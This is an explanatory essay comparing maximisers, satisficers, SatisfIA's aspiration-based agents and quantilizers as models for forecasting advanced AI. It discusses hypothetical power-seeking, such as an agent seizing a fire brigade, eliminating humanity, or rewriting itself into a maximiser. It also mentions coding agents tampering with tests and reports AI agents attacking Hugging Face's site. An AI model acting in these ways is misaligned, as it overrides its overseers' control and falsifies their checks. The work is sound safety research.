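# Non-optimising and resource-limited agents as models for predicting advanced AI

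## The ideal agent from which predictions about AI usually start

Researchers cannot observe AI systems more capable than today's, so they predict how such systems will behave by reasoning from a reference agent, a simplified agent that they assume future systems will resemble. For much of the history of AI safety research, the reference agent has come from economics and decision theory. This ideal agent knows its options, computes without limit and always takes the option it expects to turn out best. Other researchers have proposed reference agents that settle for less than the best option or have explicit limits on knowledge, time or computing power. The choice of agent matters because several well-known warnings about advanced AI follow from properties of the ideal agent that other agents might lack.

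An agent in this sense is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes how it interacts with the world as a repeating cycle. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, but receives a partial, noisy observation of it and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its utilities, which are separate. In Levine's example, a delivery drone could carry a bomb if it had a different goal, and would set a pizza down in traffic if its map marked a motorway as the customer's address.

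The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(outcome of a in state s)

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 7, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while taking it has an expected utility of 7, since she stays dry whatever the weather. If she is a maximiser, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, she takes the umbrella. If she thinks the chance of rain is only 20%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 8, so she leaves it.

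Over a longer period, a maximiser compares whole policies in the same way. It works out how likely each policy is to produce each possible course of events, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The number of cases grows very fast with the number of steps. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences of actions, even before counting chance events. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback of this picture.

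The limiting case is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over those that remain. No physical computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which will produce an output.

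### The argument from exploitation

The usual case for predicting advanced AI from an ideal maximiser does not assume that anyone will build AIXI. The argument is that a sufficiently capable system will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever happens inside it, because choosing in any other way would leave it open to exploitation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, developed it in several essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

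In this debate, exploitation means specifically a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts willingly, that leaves it with a certain loss. The standard example is a money pump. In the version in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C. Because it prefers B, it accepts a trader's offer of B in exchange for C and one penny. For another penny it swaps B for A, and for a third penny it swaps A for C. It now has C again but three pence less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

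Even intelligent people can have such cyclic preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job candidate who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because the salary is so much higher, and who pays the dean $20 to make the exchange. Someone who chooses by salary when the gap is wide and by rank when it is narrow can end up with preferences that form a cycle.

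According to the textbook, the simple form of the argument has a serious flaw. One gap is that an agent that looks ahead can stop the pump. Suppose it knows that all three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading. It can foresee that if it accepts A, it will later pay to return to C and end up three pence poorer. Since it prefers B to C, it keeps B. It has paid one penny for something it wanted, and nobody has exploited it. Decision theorists have responded with pumps that also catch agents with foresight, so the argument survives in more elaborate forms.

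The link from money pumps to utility functions is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in cycles.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when the chance of C is high enough.
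- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does so when the same chance of some third prize dilutes both.

An agent whose preferences obey all four behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the expectation of that number.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley restates the resulting argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, though he rejects it. The first premise is that an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will act like expected-utility maximisers. If the argument worked, we could predict something about how machines that nobody has built will behave, without knowing anything about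 their design.

### Where the argument fails

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gathers the objections. One critic it draws on, the philosopher Adam Bales, examined each premise separately and concluded that none holds as stated, although each failure points to a weaker claim that might hold.

Nobody has produced a money pump against an agent that breaks only the continuity axiom, so the claim that breaking any one of the four axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss lacks support in that case. An agent might be so averse to outcome C that it would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, the same penny to remove a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. Paying a penny to remove a minute risk looks odd, but the agent gets something for its money, so it has no guaranteed loss. A machine that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many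 people would behave like this. A swindler who promised it infinite benefits for £100 would still have to persuade it that paying him was the best use of the £100.

Completeness is also disputed. Suppose an agent cannot rank a job abroad against a job at home, with or without a small bonus for the home job. It may swap the home job with the bonus for the job abroad, then swap that for the home job without the bonus, and so lose the bonus. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Petersen, another philosopher, has turned this into a formal rule of choice. Bales, who asks only how a system would behave and not what rationality demands, suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds after all.

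The premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation has better support. Developers will work hard to make systems competent, incompetent ones will fail in the market, and AI systems will help with the work. Bales grants that these pressures should make a system less exploitable, but doubts that they will make it completely unexploitable, because the added benefit is small. Cyclic preferences harm an agent if someone knows about the cycle, wants to use it and controls the relevant goods, or if events happen to lead the agent round it. (Omohundro's example, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, is a person who spends a lot on taxis because her preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland are cyclic.) People who take advantage of others mostly use means that consistent preferences don't protect against, such as fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market.

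Company boards offer an analogy. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may favour X over Y, Bob and Carol may favour Y over Z, and Carol and Alice may favour Z over X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences even though each member's preferences are consistent. Firms under hard competition still vote by majority. The analogy is loose, since a board has to settle disagreements between several people somehow, but it shows that competition can leave an exploitable procedure in place for a long time.

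Consistency also takes effort, which might protect the system better if it went into, say, financial knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result by the economist Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, agents cannot feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms and have to approximate. And an AI that designs its own successor may have a reason to keep cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must drop one of these preferences. A successor that prefers A to C will spend money to get A instead of C, although the original prefers C.

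Even if capable systems did act like maximisers, it is unclear what anyone would learn from that. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function U(h, a) that equals 1 if a is what the robot in fact does after the history h, and 0 otherwise. (After the first departure from the pattern, all later scores must be 0 too, or an agent might break the pattern once to collect more points afterwards.) The same trick explains away the money pump. Someone who pays a penny each time to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple looks inconsistent, but she may simply like apples on Mondays, bananas on Tuesdays, carrots on Wednesdays and apples again on Thursdays, in which case she has paid for what she wanted.

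The trick is possible because anyone applying the theorem can decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the theorem rules out no observable behaviour. If they are snapshots of the world at one moment, it rules out a good deal, but snapshots omit things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise.

This freedom allows for maximisers that are useful yet quite unlike the AI of the usual warnings. A utility function may refer to the agent's own actions. For example, if one trading program maximises profit, a second could score 1 for copying the first program's trade when the trade is lawful, 1 for doing nothing when it is not, and 0 otherwise. The second program is a consistent maximiser whose goal includes a prohibition. A utility function may also have a narrow scope. A chess engine that considers only legal moves plays far better than any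 human and never tries to unsettle its opponent. Proponents of such agents argued in 2026 that companies will want them for the same reason they want employees who respect limits, which is that even a subordinate with good values may get the calculation wrong. They concede that lawfulness is harder to score than profit. A developer can measure profits every day, whereas courts take years to rule on whether a trade was lawful, and the actions of a system much cleverer than its supervisors may be harder still to judge.

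Narrow scope is also harder to ensure than to describe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the state of the world and on the task the user has set. The assistant looks like a limited tool within any one task, but if its utility is the sum of these rewards over time, it gains by steering the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

According to Bales, the exploitation argument supports only the claim that pressure against exploitation should tend to push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers. This pressure should be strongest in situations that the systems meet often and in which someone would actually exploit them. A forecast also requires an assumption about what their utility functions contain, which no theorem provides. Bales also recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and looser notions of goal-directedness.

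### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the ideal agent reply that their worry has always been about the agents that training and competition favour, not every agent that a mathematician could define. Yudkowsky argues that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, much as natural selection did with animals, and that the agents that survive will behave as though they had ranked goals. In his view, one can write down a utility function that assigns high value to running in circles, but training would not select for it.

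Levine gives similar reasons. Competition may weed out agents whose trades leave them poorer, and reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, states a modest version of the conclusion. She says advanced AI will become more coherent until further coherence is not worth the effort, and that it will probably then be coherent enough that humans could not anticipate the remaining inconsistencies.

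This is a better argument than the one from the theorem. It assumes that developers will train systems to care about outcomes in the world, and that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will act much like a maximiser. Shah does not deny either premise, and he thinks people will likely build goal-directed systems. He objects to readers treating the theorem as if it had settled an empirical question.

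A thought experiment from the debate shows how much depends on caring about outcomes. A class of teenagers runs a pretend stock market, but they don't care about winning. They care a great deal about making prices hit their favourite numbers, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. The defenders reply that these pupils will soon run out of money, and that anyone who plays for profit will come to dominate the trading. That is right, provided that at least some of the pupils want the money.

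Training on outcomes does not determine which outcomes a system will pursue, either. Levine cites experiments in which agents that had learned from one reward pursued something else once their surroundings changed. Yudkowsky points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as an example of what training selects for. Hundreds of AI agents worked towards breaking into the company's site, and Levine notes that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. A system whose decisions kept cancelling one another out could hardly have done this. The incident is good evidence that current agents can pursue an outcome through many steps, but much weaker evidence that a single utility function would predict their behaviour elsewhere.

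### Instrumental convergence

The ideal agent matters in forecasts of risk because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, an AI that proves theorems and an AI that makes paper clips can both use more computers, and both will fail if someone switches them off. Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012.

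The derivation depends at one point on the maximiser's rule, which is to choose whatever gives the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent's only aim is to keep a certain house safe, with a utility of 1 if the house survives the century and 0 if it does not. Ordinary precautions give a 0.990 probability of success, and also seizing control of the local fire brigade would give 0.991. A maximiser seizes the fire brigade because 0.991 is greater than 0.990, and its rule does not allow it to treat 0.990 as sufficient. Control of the town might then raise the probability to 0.9911. A modest goal therefore does not by itself prevent an agent from seeking power, so long as more power always adds a little probability and the agent loses nothing it values by gaining it.

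Whether an agent will gather resources also depends on its utility function. Motors that take their commands from a random number generator will twitch for ever without gathering resources, even though Shah's construction makes them perfect maximisers. But an agent that maximises the number of its future twitches has a reason to secure spare parts and electricity, because a breakdown would reduce that number. Bales's example of a similarly broad goal is one point for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite formal results on power-seeking that cover a wide range of utility functions without a time limit, but those results are also about maximisers.

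### Departures from the ideal agent

An alternative reference agent can differ from the ideal in its rule of choice or in its resources. In the earlier umbrella example, when rain is likely, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has an expected utility of 2. A non-optimising agent has a rule of choice other than taking the best available option. It might accept any option that scores at least 1, and so leave the umbrella even though it knows that taking it is better. A resource-limited agent has explicit limits on its knowledge, computation, time or means of action. It might look for the best option and still leave the umbrella because it had no time to check the forecast. An observer who saw only that each agent left without an umbrella could not tell them apart, but more time would change the resource-limited agent's choice and not the non-optimising agent's.

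Some models fit both descriptions. In the Boltzmann model, which AI researchers often use for human decisions, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches a maximiser as β grows. At β = 0.5, it takes the umbrella about 92% of the time. One can read this as a choice rule with some randomness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another reading, in which the randomness comes from a limit on resources, because the agent has to use energy to find out which option is best.

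Authors also differ in what they claim for their agents. Some propose a design that people ought to build, while others offer a descriptive model of how real AI systems do or will behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw this distinction for expected utility theory, which they criticise separately as a way to analyse AI and as a target for designers. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. A descriptive model has to match the behaviour of real systems. Anyone proposing a design has to show that it would be safe and that someone would have reason to choose it over a maximiser. If no laboratory ever builds agents that stop once an outcome is good enough, that is a reason to leave such agents out of a forecast, but not an objection to the proposal that laboratories should build them.

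A new reference agent is useful for forecasting if it leads to a checkable prediction that the ideal agent does not. The ideal agent, likewise, is useful only if it leads to predictions. The utility function of Shah's twitching robot is a copy of its behaviour, so one must already know everything the robot will do in order to write the function down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, starts from the same observation, that every object in the universe maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour. It is a good idea to model an object as a maximiser only if its behaviour looks goal-directed to the person doing the modelling. A chess engine's behaviour does, and its goal takes one line to write and yields the prediction that the engine will play towards checkmate even in positions nobody has seen before.

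Checking a prediction of this sort means putting the system in a new situation. Levine's example is a thermostat, which in its usual setting seems to pursue a temperature. If its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools the room further as the room gets colder. An agent that pursued the temperature and knew about the new wiring would reverse its signals. One could test the guardian of the house similarly by offering it, in a simulation, control of the fire brigade, which would raise its probability of success by 0.001. A maximiser would accept. An agent content with any probability above 0.95 has no reason to prefer the offer to its existing precautions, and the choice of an agent short of computing time may depend on how long it can search.

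## Satisficers and aspiration-based agents

A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later helped to found the field of AI, introduced the idea in papers from 1955 and 1956. He meant it to describe how people and other organisms choose. Economists of the time modelled people as something close to the ideal agent, and Simon wanted a rule that real organisms could follow with the knowledge and mental capacity they have.

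In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house receives offers one at a time and takes the first that reaches $15,000, a price she considers acceptable. A maximiser would have to estimate which offers might still come, how likely each is and what waiting would cost. In his 1956 paper, Simon applies the same thinking to a simple organism that needs only food. It lives on a surface with scattered heaps of food, sees a short distance ahead and can store a limited amount of energy. It explores at random until it sees a heap, then goes there and eats. Simon calculated how its chance of survival depends on the density of food, how far it can see and how much energy it can store. In a reasonably rich environment, it survives very well without comparing one heap with another.

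Simon's satisficer is both non-optimising and resource-limited, because it settles for less than the best to avoid a search that would exceed its resources. That makes it an awkward model for very capable machines. Simon expected its threshold for an acceptable option to rise when such options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, and he noted that this would tend to leave only a few acceptable options. A machine that searches quickly would find acceptable options easily, so its threshold would rise and its choices would become closer to a maximiser's. AI safety researchers have mostly discussed satisficers with fixed thresholds.

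### Armstrong's objection

Suppose a satisficer values each paper clip at 1 and has an expected utility threshold of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paper clips, it has met the threshold. It has no reason to build more factories or keep recounting the clips.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this gives little protection. A satisficer with the utility function U sometimes passes over the option with the highest expected U, so in general

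E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

The exception is a world in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser. Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser. This may be easier for a system that can edit its own code. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every variant of this move.

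A commenter on his post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paper clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, which gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy before the toss would not need to rewrite itself, because it would commit to refusing the 9, but it would then already act as a maximiser does.

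A satisficer that cannot edit itself might build a separate maximiser to meet its target, and the maximiser might keep optimising after the target is met.

"Want" is too strong a word except in cases like Sally's. The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is, but a satisficer usually has many acceptable options, and its rule does not determine which one it takes. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer that arrives. If a machine did the same, whether it turned itself into a maximiser would depend on the order in which it considered its options, which its designers might partly control. Still, an agent provides little safety if it is indifferent between buying a box of paper clips and building a paper-clip maximiser.

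A satisficer with a threshold on expected utility may also accept extreme gambles. A plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paper clips has an expected total of 10, so the satisficer may choose it even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. Giving no value to paper clips after the ninth would make the agent reject this gamble, but the agent would then be a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and would keep looking for ways to make its nine paper clips slightly more certain. Armstrong's critics in the discussion mostly had this second agent in mind, and he agreed that it is a maximiser from the start.

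### An upper limit on expected utility

Armstrong later described an agent that aims to keep its expected utility between a lower bound, q, and an upper bound, r. It will generally not turn itself into a maximiser of U, because that might take its expected utility above r.

In his example, the agent will learn two random numbers, x and y, each uniform between 0 and 1, and will then choose one as its utility. Always taking the higher number gives 2/3 on average, tossing a coin gives 1/2, and always taking the lower number gives 1/3. If the agent's band is narrow and around 2/3, it has to maximise or come very close. If the band is around 1/2, it can toss a coin.

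Armstrong also considers a mixed policy, which takes the higher number when both are above 1/2 and tosses a coin otherwise. Both numbers are above 1/2 with probability 1/4, and the higher one then averages 5/6. With probability 1/2 they fall on either side of 1/2, and the coin toss averages 1/2. With probability 1/4 both are below 1/2, and the coin toss averages 1/4. The expected utility is therefore

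1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48

Armstrong gives 19/48 because he enters 1/3 where the calculation needs 5/6. This is too low, since tossing a coin every time gives 24/48 and the mixed policy never does worse than the coin on average. The error does not affect his point, because an agent whose band lies around 25/48 can still follow the mixed policy, and no natural utility function would lead a maximiser to it.

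The result shows only that the agent has no general reason to maximise U. The agent might still maximise something else. If it faces no uncertainty, for example, it could turn itself into a maximiser of a function that equals 1 when U lies within the band and 0 otherwise. It may also prefer ignorance. Suppose its band lies around 1/2 and it always takes the higher of two numbers when it knows both. Learning the numbers would then raise its expected utility to 2/3, which is outside the band.

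### How an aspiration-based agent chooses

SatisfIA is a project of about 15 volunteers, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. It has developed algorithms for agents that try to bring a measurable quantity within a range. Users choose the quantity and the range, which the project calls an aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, which has an objective of which more is better but stops short of the maximum, these agents have no such objective. For example, a system that managed the climate might be asked to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. SatisfIA offers this as a design proposal, not a descriptive model.

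SatisfIA's *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* illustrates the algorithm with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys either three apples or six. Suppose the household wants the expected total to be between 3 and 4.

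The robot first works out the feasible range of each action, from the lowest to the highest expected total it could still achieve after taking that action. Walking has a range of 3 to 6. Public transport has a range of 2 to 4, because 2/3 × 3 = 2 and 2/3 × 6 = 4. Staying at home can only give 0.

Next, the robot gives each action its own aspiration. If the household's interval fits within the action's range, the robot keeps it. Otherwise, it shifts the interval, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits. The interval from 3 to 4 fits both walking and public transport, so the robot may choose either. When the actions it is considering lie on either side of the target, it chooses between them at random. With a target of exactly 2.5, for instance, it could walk and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and stay at home with probability 1/6.

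Suppose that the robot takes public transport. It now has to pass its aspiration on to whatever state it reaches, and it does so by keeping the same relative position within the feasible range. If m is the midpoint of its aspiration, L and H are the ends of the action's range, and L′ and H′ are the ends of the range in the new state, the new midpoint is

m′ = L′ + (m − L)/(H − L) × (H′ − L′)

The midpoint of the household's interval is 3.5, three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. At the market the feasible range is 3 to 6, and three quarters of the way up is 5.25. The robot's aspiration there is an interval of the same width centred on 5.25, from 4.75 to 5.75. To meet it, the robot buys six apples with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, its feasible range and its aspiration are both 0. Over the whole trip, the expected total is 2/3 × 5.25 = 3.5, the midpoint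 of the household's interval.

SatisfIA proves that this always works if the agent's model gives the right probabilities and the original interval lies within the feasible range. A maximiser would walk and buy six apples every time. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 might do the same, because 6 meets the threshold. The aspiration-based robot cannot, because its expected total would be 6, which is outside its interval.

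However, the guarantee covers only the average. On half of its trips the robot buys six apples, as many as the maximiser would. It buys three on a sixth of its trips and none on a third. In a more alarming example from SatisfIA, an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate could get the average temperature exactly right by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

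### Choosing safely among the permitted actions

Many policies usually meet an aspiration, so the agent can choose one that isn't drastic. SatisfIA tried some simple criteria for this choice on paper, using an agent that collects apples. The agent can harvest or eat at most six apples a day and has seven days to collect fourteen, so two a day would be enough.

One criterion is to keep the agent's aspiration near the middle of its feasible range. Under it, the agent harvests the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days. Another is to keep each day's harvest small. Under that one, the agent does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and has to harvest six on each of the last two. With the two criteria added together, it starts by harvesting six apples, then four, then two, then one. SatisfIA attributes the failures to the criteria's one-step lookahead.

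*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) discusses criteria that cover a longer horizon. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, so that the agent avoids positions from which a malfunction would cause chaos. Another measures how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what humans do in similar tasks. The paper advises against strictly minimising any of these measures, because that would be optimising again, and the measure might omit something important. Instead, the agent should choose its actions at random, with higher probability for those that score well.

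One argument for aspiration-based agents is that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be unusually harmful. Quantilizers, which sample from the better options, rest on a similar idea. The argument seems right for buying apples, where most ways of completing the task are harmless. It is less convincing for controlling the world's temperature, since any action with a large enough effect is likely to be drastic.

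The same work extends the algorithm to several quantities. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. With two quantities, it finds three reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle around a point in the target region. Mixing the three policies can achieve any expected total inside the triangle, so the agent shifts and shrinks its aspiration to keep it inside the corresponding triangle at every later step.

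Dima and colleagues tested how much computation it takes to find the reference policies. Their test environments were branching trees with two actions at each step, two possible results of each action, and random probabilities and changes in the quantities. The average number of search rounds appeared to grow in proportion to the number of quantities, though they could not prove that it always does. Their preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that reinforcement learning can replace the exact calculations when an environment is too large for them. These results are encouraging about the computation required, but we cannot conclude from them whether such an agent would cause less harm than a maximiser.

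The algorithm also does not settle Armstrong's objection, because an aspiration-based agent might meet its target by getting another system to maximise something. The SatisfIA project acknowledges this but leaves it out of scope.

### Is an agent that optimises nothing a coherent idea?

Heitzig believes that no powerful AI should optimise any objective. He assumes that highly capable AI will arrive soon enough, and that it will be powerful, either because people give it power or because it can take it. He also assumes that a powerful AI could produce a world of very low welfare by optimising any objective that doesn't match welfare almost perfectly. He thinks nobody can specify welfare that well, since welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. If so, any objective we could give a powerful AI to optimise might lead to disaster.

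Whether "might" justifies "must not" depends on how likely the disaster is and on what the alternative would do. Heitzig also wants to limit the power of every agent, human or artificial, because a powerful agent with bad aims can do great harm even if it optimises nothing. SatisfIA's working rule is narrower than his slogan. It forbids an agent to maximise any function of the state or history of the world, but might allow it to maximise, say, the randomness of its own policy within certain constraints.

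Critics have replied that an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent, but they rely on the argument from exploitation, which has the same gaps here as before. Heitzig grants that every behaviour fits some utility function, as in Shah's case of the twitching robot, but replies that the program never uses that function to choose. SatisfIA therefore defines a maximiser by its mechanism, as an agent that runs a procedure to find a function's maximum and then acts on the result. The apple-shopping robot calculates the policies with the highest and lowest totals, but only to learn what is feasible.

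The robot's attitude to risk also differs from that of any maximiser that cares only about the number of apples. With an aspiration of 3 to 4, it would reject a guaranteed six apples and a guaranteed zero, but it would accept a coin toss between the two, which has an expected total of 3. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a gamble to both of its prizes, because the gamble's expected utility lies between theirs. The robot would be easy to exploit if, after winning six apples, it would pay to toss again. The rule for passing on aspirations prevents this. When the robot accepts the toss, its aspiration becomes 6 if the coin falls one way and 0 if it falls the other, so it is satisfied with either result.

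Another critic accepted that such agents are possible but thought they did not address the real danger, which is a highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours. The critic argued that instrumental convergence does not depend on maximising. Heitzig agreed that power would help a non-maximiser too, but said he had yet to see a formal argument that it would be as likely as a maximiser to pursue power. (Theorems on power-seeking do extend to satisficers.) The critic also pointed out that an AI with the limited goal of making a billion paper clips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds of success. Heitzig replied that an aspiration in his algorithms includes a desired probability of success well below 100%, so the agent has no reason to keep improving its odds.

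That answer works, but it can make the agent do its job less well. In the example of the agent that guards a house, ordinary precautions succeed with probability 0.990. If the agent aspires to a probability between 0.95 and 0.97, it has no reason to take over the fire brigade, but it also has to weaken its ordinary precautions. If the upper limit is 1, it can keep them, but then it is a satisficer, and taking over the fire brigade is acceptable again. Its designers would have to rely on the additional safety criteria to prevent that.

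### Would current training produce a satisficer?

The usual reinforcement learning methods do not aim to produce a satisficer. They make actions with higher rewards more likely, and they set no level of reward that counts as enough. Developers stop training when they run out of money or the gains become small. The resulting system falls short of the maximum reward, but it has not learned to treat a lower reward as enough.

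*Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train satisficers deliberately. One example is an agent that shops on the internet and would have to go through thousands of offers to be sure of the best deal. In a rich enough environment, an agent looking for the best option would never finish exploring. The paper's algorithm lets the agent trade performance against the amount of information it needs to learn. In each situation, the agent looks for a way of acting that requires as little information as possible while keeping the expected squared shortfall from the best action within a limit. If the limit is zero, the agent has to learn the best action, and if there is no limit, it learns nothing and acts at random.

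The algorithm was tested in small grid worlds where an agent searches for goal squares. Changing one parameter produced policies with various levels of performance, and when the optimal policy was attainable, the algorithm learned it more efficiently than the standard method it was based on. So developers can train something like Simon's satisficer, but they have to tune the parameter separately for each problem. The agent also settles for less because using information takes resources, and it might not settle for less if that took few resources.

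Pass-or-fail rewards seem to be a more common source of satisficers. Developers often train coding systems with a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Such a system gains nothing by improving a program that already passes, and if slow answers reduce its reward, it will learn to stop early. But the training still favours whatever raises the probability of a pass, so it pushes the system towards being a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That kind of agent has no reason to write a better program than the tests require, but it may tamper with the tests to make a reward of 1 more likely.

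Imitation is a more promising route. If Simon was right that people often settle for good enough, a model trained to predict human behaviour will learn from many examples of this and may copy it. The decision transformer is a neural network that learns to predict which action leads to a given total reward. Its user then asks for a particular total, which need not be the highest. SatisfIA calls it the closest existing design to its own.

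One of SatisfIA's working hypotheses, nevertheless, is that programmers must write the decision rule for an agent of this kind to be safe, because a rule that emerges from training might be a maximiser's. This excludes systems in which a single large neural network learns the whole policy, such as today's language models.

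## Quantilizers, which sample from the better options

Choosing at random among adequate actions is safe only when most adequate actions are harmless. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a quantilizer, which chooses at random from a distribution of actions that people already trust. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, suggests using a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. Taylor presented the quantilizer as a design proposal at a workshop in 2016.

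A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and samples from that. Suppose a human trader would do nothing with probability 50%, make a small trade with probability 30%, a medium one with probability 15% and a large one with probability 5%, and that larger trades have higher expected profits. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the large and medium trades, which together have a probability of 20%. It makes the large trade with probability 5/20 = 25% and the medium one with probability 75%. With q = 1 it would imitate the human. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser, except that it never does anything the human would never do.

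Quantilizers stop short of the maximum because a utility function is usually only a proxy for what people want. For example, a maximiser that counts only trading profits ignores whether it causes a market crash. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes four ways this can happen. The highest scores may be partly luck. The proxy may be correlated with the goal without causing it, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. Someone may manipulate the proxy. A strong search may also reach unusual options where the proxy no longer matches the goal, even though the two agreed on every ordinary option. Quantilizers address this last problem, which is hard to anticipate because the proxy may work well while the search is weak.

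### The guarantee

Let p(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding everything below the top fraction q multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, in any unit, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

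expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose q = 0.05 and an action drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000. The quantilizer then causes a disaster with probability at most 20 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 500. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are disastrous, or why. The risk reaches 1 in 500 only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 5%. If disasters are equally common at every level of expected utility, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always takes the highest-ranked action, even if that action is a disaster.

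No other rule achieves more expected utility with the same guarantee. A rule that gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer achieves the most expected utility within this limit because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows until the total reaches 1.

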